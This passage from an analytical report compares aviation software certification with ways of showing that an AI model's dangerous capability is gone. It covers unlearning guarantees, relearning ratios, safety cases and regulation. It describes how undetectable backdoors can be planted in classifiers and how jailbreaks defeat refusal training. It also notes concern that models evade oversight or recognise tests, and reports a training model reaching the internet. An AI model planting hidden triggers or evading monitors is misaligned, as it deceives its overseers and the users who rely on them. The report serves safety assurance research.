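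The margin of error is a bigger problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of the true average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use this to calculate the sample size needed for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. Setting e^(−2nt²) = 0.01 with t = 10⁻⁹ gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million inputs a second. Under the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the same limit and confidence would require 4.6 billion clean results.

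The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks by design, and the main example, an emergency braking system, is illustrative and uses no measurements from a real car. For a switched-off capability, the proposal's first stage may be the most useful, because it requires someone other than the developer to publish the acceptable failure rate before testing begins. This would address Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to companies setting their own limits.

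### Guarantees about the training data

Mathematics can say more about the data behind a model than about what the model can do. The usual definition borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how to hide one person's record in the results of a calculation. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, set it out. Let M be the unlearned model and R a model that the developer retrained without the forget set. Training is partly random, so both could turn out in many ways. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

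P(M in S) ≤ e^ε · P(R in S) + δ,

and the same holds with M and R swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that the two are almost impossible to tell apart.

The set S can be defined by any property of the weights, including "relearns virology within 100 steps". If 1% of retrained models would have that property, and ε is 0.1 and δ is 10⁻⁵, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models would have it. The guarantee therefore covers relearning attacks, unlike a comparison of outputs.

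When ε and δ are both 0, the method is called exact unlearning. The simplest way to do this is to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Deleting an FT-LoRA adapter also achieves exact unlearning for the labelled text, which the base model never saw.

Certified methods try to avoid retraining by adding noise. Suppose a developer can prove that the unlearned weights are within a distance Δ of the weights that retraining would give. If the developer adds random noise to every weight, and we imagine the same noise in the retrained model, a standard deviation of

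σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

is enough to make the two (ε, δ)-close when ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.7Δ. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise as a whole would be about 800,000 times as large as the distance it has to hide. It would ruin the model unless Δ were minute.

Proving that Δ is small is easiest when the training loss has a single lowest point, as it does for some simple linear models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) certified such models in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. A deep network's loss has many low points, and two training runs can end far apart. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid assumptions about the loss by adding noise throughout fine-tuning on the retain set, but they demonstrated this on small image classifiers. Marino and colleagues note that measuring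 closeness directly in large models would take too much computation, so researchers use substitutes such as accuracy on the forgotten material.

Even exact unlearning guarantees only that the forget set no longer influences the model, which may still have learned the capability from other data. For example, the filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained met the standard of exact unlearning but still did almost as well on influenza as the unfiltered ones. More generally, Marino and colleagues point out that a fact or concept may have no identifiable location in either the model or the data.

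A model's finished weights can't prove that unlearning took place, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. In ordinary training, each step moves the weights by the average of the changes computed from a small batch of examples. Suppose a batch contains a forbidden example that would change a weight by 2 and a permitted one that would change it by 4. The average is 3. Two other permitted examples, with changes of 1 and 5, have the same average and would move the weight to the same place. By swapping batches, a developer could write a false training log that leads to the same weights, or nearly the same, without the forbidden example. Because the weights are consistent with both histories, an auditor has to check the procedure that the developer actually ran.

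This matters most for privacy claims, because people have a right to know whether a company used their data. For a dangerous capability, the model's training history matters less than how easily someone can get the skill out of the weights. But a developer who offers a training log as evidence of filtering faces the same objection, and needs to show that nobody wrote the log after training.

### Proofs about what a network will do

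A proof about behaviour would avoid the question of where a capability came from. Avionics engineers already use proof tools on ordinary code. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe one called Astrée, which checks programs of up to a few million lines for errors such as reading outside a list. Its method is sound, which means that if it reports no such errors, there are none under its stated assumptions. However, it occasionally reports an error that isn't there. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether the program is correct, so every tool has some limitation.

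The same reasoning works on a small network. The earlier unit with output max(0, a + b + 2c − 1) should turn on only when c = 1. A proof tool sets c to 0, lets a and b take any value from 0 to 1, and calculates that the total inside the max is between −1 and 1. Because the total can be positive, the tool cannot confirm the requirement. If the weights on a and b were 0.5, the total could never exceed 0, and the tool would have proved the requirement for every input.

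Such range calculations become less precise in larger networks. If a later unit subtracts one copy of a from another, the answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. These overestimates build up from layer to layer until the tool can confirm almost nothing. Exact methods avoid them by working through the possible combinations of units that are on and off, but the work can grow exponentially. Levy and Perl report that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and that it becomes impractical beyond a few thousand units. Its best-known success is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. One exact method took hours on those and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Even a language model with 7 billion weights is far too large for exact verification.

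Faster computers or better algorithms might raise that limit, but the developer would still need a precise statement to prove. Such a statement is fairly easy to write for a collision-avoidance network, because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed and the outputs are scores for a few manoeuvres. An engineer can express "whenever the other aircraft is within this range and closing, the network does not advise staying on course" as a set of inequalities.

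"The model never gives a hazardous answer" is much harder to write down. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so a strict "never" would be false even for a model that had learned nothing. The requirement has to be a limit on probability:

for every prompt x, P(answer in H, given x) ≤ q,

where H is the set of hazardous answers and q is a very small number. Nobody can list H. The developer could name particular texts, such as one specific recipe, but a paraphrase or a translation would fall outside the list. The developer could also define H as whatever a classifier flags. The proof would then inherit every mistake the classifier makes, and it would have to cover two networks instead of one. Some hazards don't belong to any single answer, since attackers have split requests into pieces that each look harmless.

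A proof would also hold only for the weights the developer analysed. For an open-weight model, the proof would have to cover every set of weights an attacker could reach with a given amount of training.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Testers can usually unlock a password-locked model by training it, but a maker could use cryptography to hide a behaviour far more thoroughly from anyone who inspects the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their setting, a malicious trainer keeps a secret key and delivers a classifier that seems to work normally. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want from the classifier.

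One of their theorems covers an inspector who can run the model but not look inside. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. The trainer can take any classifier and add a check for a valid signature hidden in the input. Only someone with the key can produce such a signature. An efficient algorithm that can query both the original and the altered classifier has at most a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ, so even 3 billion clean test results would not help rule out such a check.

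Another theorem covers an inspector who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of classifier, which transforms the input using randomly chosen waves, called random Fourier features, and learns only how to weight the results. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data but draws the supposedly random numbers from a rigged distribution. To distinguish the result from a normally trained classifier, the inspector would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

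If these assumptions hold, nobody can build a general detector that reliably certifies that a model from an untrusted maker contains no hidden behaviour. This is the strongest support for the sceptical view, but its scope is narrow. The theorem about visible weights covers simple classifiers, not language models, and both theorems require a trainer who sets out to deceive. No secret key protects a skill that a model picked up by accident in pretraining, so an honest developer looking for it faces no cryptographic barrier.

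The theorems also don't rule out evidence from a trusted record of the training. An inspector who has watched the training, or can rerun parts of it, doesn't need to find a backdoor by examining the finished weights. The record has to cover the random numbers as well as the data and code, because a trainer can plant the second kind of backdoor through the random numbers alone. The inspector could supply these numbers or generate them jointly with the developer. To answer the objection from Thudi and colleagues, the developer could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each batch before training on it, so that nobody could substitute another batch later. An inspector could then rely on the record to check that labelled text never changed a modular model's core, but only testing could show what the core learned from other text.

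## What standard of proof would be enough, and how current methods measure up

The four views disagree about both methods and how much evidence should be enough. A provider might call a capability switched off once paid testers stop finding ways to reach it. An avionics engineer would also want to know which part of the program produces the capability, what keeps that part from running, and whether any other part could do the same job.

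Developers could make six claims about an unwanted capability. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Users it protects against | Closest avionics requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use: the model doesn't show the capability | A large sample of everyday prompts, with an upper limit on the failure rate | People who aren't trying to misuse the model | Tests that the overlay stays off with normal inputs |
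| Hostile prompts: no prompt brings it out | Attacks by skilled people and automated searches, with stated budgets | Anyone who can only send prompts | Robustness tests with abnormal inputs |
| Probes: the activations hold no trace of it | Probes at several layers, during hostile prompts, on this model and a reference model | The same users, and anyone who can read or edit activations | Structural coverage, which also looks inside the program during tests |
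| Relearning: restoring it costs as much as teaching it to a reference model | Retraining of both models, using the best attack on each | Anyone who can fine-tune the model or has its weights | Removal of dead code |
| Isolation: the part responsible doesn't run, and no other part produces the capability | Inspection of the switch, training records, and tests of the rest of the model | Prompt users, and holders of the weights if the developer deletes the part | The full evidence for deactivated code |
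| Proof: a theorem rules it out | A proof whose assumptions match the model in use | Whoever the assumptions cover | Formal methods, which DO-178C allows but doesn't require |

These claims are only roughly ordered by strength, because a model can meet a stronger claim and fail a weaker one. Retraining a filtered model may take as much work as teaching the reference model, yet a user who pastes the right passage into the prompt can still get a useful answer. With RMU, by contrast, probes got nothing useful from the unlearned model, but retraining brought most of the knowledge back.

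Probes also need a control. Testers train a probe on questions with known answers, so it may learn some of the subject itself or pick up shortcuts in the questions. If a probe gets the right answer 35% of the time from an unlearned model but only 25% from a reference model that never had the knowledge, some of that knowledge probably remains in the unlearned model. If the two scores are equal, the probe has found no trace of it.

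With a switchable module, engineers can verify the first half of the isolation claim much as they would for the cockpit display. For the second half, they have nothing like coverage analysis and have to rely on training records and relearning tests.

### Putting a number on removal

For an open-weight model, the relearning claim matters most, and a developer can express it as a ratio:

R = C_u / C_ref.

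C_u is the number of retraining tokens the unlearned model needs to reach a target score, and C_ref is the number the reference model needs to reach it. In the invented example below, the original model scores 60% on a test and the testers set the target at 55%.

| Model | Retraining needed to reach 55% | R |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, which never saw the material | 200 million tokens | 1 by definition |
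| Unlearned model A | 10 million tokens | 0.05 |
| Unlearned model B | 200 million tokens | 1 |

An attacker who starts from model A saves 95% of the training, so its weights must still hold much of what the reference model lacks. The share of knowledge that remains may not be 95%, because the last few points of a score can take far more training than the first few. An attacker gains nothing by starting from model B. A ratio well above 1 would probably mean that unlearning had damaged the model's general ability to learn, and the developer should check for that before treating the higher ratio as extra safety.

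R can be calculated from some published results. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, retraining restored the biology knowledge after 13 million tokens in the RMU model and 85 million in the model trained without biology articles. With the latter as the reference, R is about 0.15 for RMU and about 1.08 for SGTM, their own method. The SGTM model's slightly lower general ability could explain why its R is above 1.

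The ratio measures whether removal worked, but not how much protection it gives. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that the attack on the filtered models would cost about $50 for 300 million tokens. At that price, retraining the reference model in the example would cost $33 and retraining model A less than $2, both trivial amounts. A developer therefore has to report C_ref as well as R, along with how hard the training texts are to get.

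Testers can also get R wrong. If they stop at 20 million tokens without reaching the target score, they have shown only that R is at least 0.1. If poor settings make their attack on the unlearned model use four times as many tokens as necessary, a true ratio of 0.25 will look like 1. R also depends on the target score, because two retraining curves can start far apart and meet later. It would be better to report R at several scores and to train several reference models, since models from two runs of the same training never relearn at exactly the same speed.

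Roland and colleagues used the same small sample for every model in their retraining test. The test takes fewer resources than measuring R and is good for ranking methods, but it can't show how much a better-funded attacker would have to spend.

The main obstacle is the reference model, because training one at full size means pretraining twice. A developer could instead train pairs of small models and extrapolate. A pair in which each model used 1% of the full computation would add only 2% to the total. However, the filtering studies have conflicting results on whether larger models relearn a removed capability more or less easily, so nobody yet knows how to extrapolate reliably.

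### How the methods compare

The next table compares the main methods against the six claims. Most entries for unlearning, filtering and modules are based on models far smaller than the leading ones.

| Claim | Refusal training | Outside barriers | Unlearning | Data filtering | Switchable modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Mostly met: the model declines requests it recognises | Mostly met: classifiers catch most of the rest | Met on tests: scores fall close to chance | Usually met, but filtered protein models still did well on influenza | Partly met: prediction gets worse, but nobody has tested dangerous tasks |
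| Hostile prompts | Not met: it stopped only 14% of advanced jailbreaks | Partly met: successes are rare, but testers still find some | Varies: RMU resisted rewording, while a search defeated several other methods | Partly met: there are few facts to extract, but the user can supply them | Unclear: a prompt can't set the switch, but the core may know some of the subject |
| Probes | Unlikely: training leaves the knowledge in place | Not met: the model behind the barrier is unchanged | Varies: probes failed on RMU and succeeded on ELM | Likely for facts the model never saw | Likely for a deleted module, but the core needs its own test |
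| Relearning | Not met: less than $200 of computing undid it | Not met: anyone with the weights can leave the barrier out | Not yet met, except by distilling small models into new weights | Met for the text the filter caught | Nearly met: about as resistant as filtering, against small attacks |
| Isolation | Not met: no separate part exists | Not met: the capability still runs | Not met: the changes are in shared weights | No part to isolate, but records can show what the developer left out | Half met: engineers can verify the switch, but not what the core has learned |
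| Proof | None | Possible for an access rule in ordinary code, but not for a classifier | Only for simple or small models | Exact for the excluded data, but not for the capability | Exact for the labelled data if the core never trains on it |

Filtering meets the relearning claim almost by definition, because a filtered model is the reference model for whatever text the filter removed. The claim's value depends on how much of the hazardous text the filter caught. If it missed a tenth of the hazardous documents, a fairer reference would be a model trained without those documents too, and R measured against it could fall well below 1.

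Barriers outside the model look weak in the lower half of the table because those claims are about the model itself. A provider that keeps its weights secure can reasonably ignore the relearning claim for users who only send prompts, but not if it sells fine-tuning through an API.

### What a removal test should cover

The six claims are mostly about how hard somebody tries to get the capability back. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, divide the evidence into six dimensions, and only one of them, robustness, is about recovery attempts. The others are:

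- Efficacy: how far the influence of the target has fallen.
- Specificity: whether unrelated information, including facts close to the target, is intact.
- Utility: whether the model still does its other tasks well.
- Persistence: whether the target stays gone after later updates and use.
- Completeness: whether the tests covered every component and route that matters.

They turn these into a rule for passing. Let V be the remaining influence of the target, measured for each route p, each kind of access or attack a, and each time h after the removal. Let Q be performance on what the model should keep and D the unintended change to other behaviour. The model passes only if

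V(p, a, h) ≤ ε_p, Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ

for every route, attack and time on the list. The developer has to set the limits ε, η and κ before judging the result. One bad route is enough to fail, a missing test never counts as a pass, and the developer can't rescue a failed result by declaring the awkward component out of scope. This is much closer to requirements-based testing than most unlearning papers get, and it would partly answer the complaint by Khlaaf and Myers West that AI companies choose vague thresholds.

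Suppose an assistant could reveal a subject it was meant to forget through its ordinary answers, web search, saved memory, a fine-tuning service, or a compressed copy for phones. If the developer tests four of these five routes and three pass, test coverage is 80% and pass coverage is 60%. Xu and colleagues warn that such percentages depend on how the developer counts routes. Splitting one of the passing routes into two would raise pass coverage to 67% without changing the assistant. Structural coverage is harder to manipulate because a program has a definite list of statements, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways to get information out of an AI system.

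The survey compares five well-known evaluations of standalone models, including TOFU and the WMDP paper. None had a qualifying test of completeness. Two had partial evidence of persistence, from retesting the model after a change such as retraining or compression. According to Xu and colleagues, passing such tests supports a claim of removal only for the routes, attacks and times tested, and gives no formal guarantee.

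Completeness matters more once a model has memory and tools. In one experiment in the survey, researchers planted made-up secrets in an assistant's stored conversations and then deleted the original entries. Prompts could still extract some of the secrets from summaries the assistant had saved. Deleting the summaries too reduced measured leakage to zero. The model's weights never changed, so a relearning test would have been irrelevant.

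The survey also includes a rare example of unlearning aimed at a skill. A method called ToolDelete trained a model with 7 billion weights to lose the ability to use a fifth of its software tools. Its score with those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the others barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3. The removal was impressively selective, but using a particular tool is an unusually well-defined skill, with its own name and training examples.

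Xu and colleagues also ask for two controls. One is a reference model that has gone through the same retraining. The other, used in automated prompt searches, is a set of strings that the model never learned.

### Arguing that a model cannot do the harm

Test results alone don't settle whether a model is safe to release, so AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, the form of argument that Holloway and Graydon found implicit in DO-178C.

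According to Habli and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry followed after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal. This suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules. But safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, as investigators found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, and critics point out that there is little robust evidence that they work.

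*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) brought the idea to the most capable general-purpose models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The simplest explanation is an inability argument, which has three steps:

1. Causing a certain harm takes at least a certain level of skill.
2. Competent testers could not get the model to that level.
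3. Nothing that users can do, such as fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools, would close the gap.

If all three hold, the model can't do the harm, and it doesn't matter whether its safeguards work or what it would do if it were more capable. The alternative is to accept that the model has the skill and argue that safeguards will stop anyone from misusing it.

Developers use unlearning and filtering to try to make an inability argument for a model that would otherwise be too capable. The third step determines how much evidence the developer needs. For a hosted model without fine-tuning, the claim about hostile prompts would be enough. For an open-weight model, the developer would also need to show a high relearning cost, and a ratio near 1 would not be enough if anyone could retrain the model for $33.

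The second step is getting harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release. METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities without developing more hard tasks. It still judged the model probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but relied partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. A trend is weaker evidence of inability than a test the model failed.

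### What developers ask of themselves

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a partial inability argument. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, makes eight main claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Anthropic also lists limitations, including that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

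METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating research. So even with extensive access, developer and reviewer could disagree about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Any safety claim that depends on limited capabilities is also temporary, because the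 developer has to argue it again for each more capable model.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Any argument that Astra is safe to release therefore has to depend on safeguards, because OpenAI can no longer use the inability argument for cybersecurity risk.

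Later that month OpenAI set out early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

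OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers a model's path from research to staff use to public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model. The company relies on alignment training, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring, all of which leave the capability in the model.

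One part of this system does resemble avionics. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't rely on each researcher to write a stop function. If the control fails, the output also stops. Engineers could verify this mechanism much as they would verify the check on the terrain overlay. But it switches off the whole model, and somebody has to notice a problem first. In September, OpenAI's monitoring took up to 15 minutes to detect that a model in training had reached the internet through a badly configured service, and stopping the work took two and a half hours.

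### Whether regulators demand removal

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps providers comply with the AI Act, does not appear to require evidence that a capability is gone. Under the July 2025 version, providers of the most capable models should assess systemic risks and reduce them to a level they can justify. Their safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they release the model. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, but also refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. For an open-weight model, robustness to fine-tuning comes close to the relearning claim, but the code does not specify a reference model or a passing ratio.

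OpenAI (2026) takes the same approach in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to show how its practices match the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework describes how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. It applies to models OpenAI has released externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight.

Privacy law comes closer to requiring removal because it gives people a right to erasure, but Xu and colleagues note that its wording doesn't define the technical result a developer has to achieve. A company could delete a record, train the model not to repeat it, or retrain from scratch, and call any of these erasure.

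Outside checks of AI models are becoming more common, but developers can choose whether to allow them, while aircraft manufacturers can't refuse a regulator's inspection. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a secure place on site to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models.

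### More than aviation asks, or less

There are good reasons to ask for more evidence than avionics certification requires. Certification deals with accidents, while an attacker searches for the one input that defeats a check. Regulators can ground a fleet when they discover a fault, but the developer of an open-weight model has to defend in advance against attacks that people will invent years later.

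Drawing on long experience of critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) stress in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that these systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods don't scale up to provide it. Engineers usually show that a system meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. When they have only weak assurance for one component, they compensate by adding another, such as a simple guard backed by strong evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the AI safety frameworks they examined instead relied on red-teaming and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

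However, they report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its safety requirements. That record rests on fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof. The accidents have come from flaws in the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not accounted for the failure of a single sensor. An AI developer who copied only the rules for deactivated code would be copying the part of aviation safety that already works best. They would still have to find the hazards and write requirements that cover them, which is where aviation safety fails.

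This weakens the case for demanding a mathematical guarantee and suggests that nobody can judge a switched-off capability by looking at the model alone. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a foundation model is hard to assess this way, because its developer doesn't know where others will use it. They ask which general claims about the model would help those users most. A good candidate would be a published figure for how much training it takes to restore the capability, since anyone planning to release or fine-tune the model could use it.

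One argument for a lower standard of proof is that most unwanted capabilities can't kill anyone. A shop that doesn't want its chatbot to give tax advice needs evidence about ordinary use and perhaps a few hostile prompts, and a reference model would be a waste of money. Avionics also matches its requirements to the stakes, with no objectives for level E software and the most for level A. Habli and colleagues describe the same principle for safety cases, where people expect more detailed evidence when a system is more critical, novel or uncertain.

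Cost is a more awkward argument, because the most dangerous capabilities are the ones that need expensive evidence. A second pretraining run could double the cost of developing a leading model. A developer might reply that other models already have the capability, or that the money would protect more people if spent on monitoring. Those replies are reasonable for a hosted model, where the provider can correct a mistake, but weak for a model with open weights, where it can't.

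Aviation's graded levels therefore seem more useful here than its specific rules for deactivated code. A regulator could set the required level of evidence according to the worst harm a capability could do and what users can do to the model. For a dangerous skill in a hosted model, the developer would need strong evidence that hostile prompts don't bring it out, along with monitoring and a quick way to fix failures. For the same skill in an open-weight model, the developer would need to show a relearning ratio near 1 and a reference cost high enough to stop the people it is worried about.

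For some capabilities, no developer could meet the second condition. The filtered protein models are an example, because the missing data are mostly public and retraining is cheap. Even if a developer proved that the capability had been completely removed, almost anyone who can fine-tune the model could restore it. The developer would have to withhold the weights or persuade others to restrict the data, because better evidence of removal would not help.
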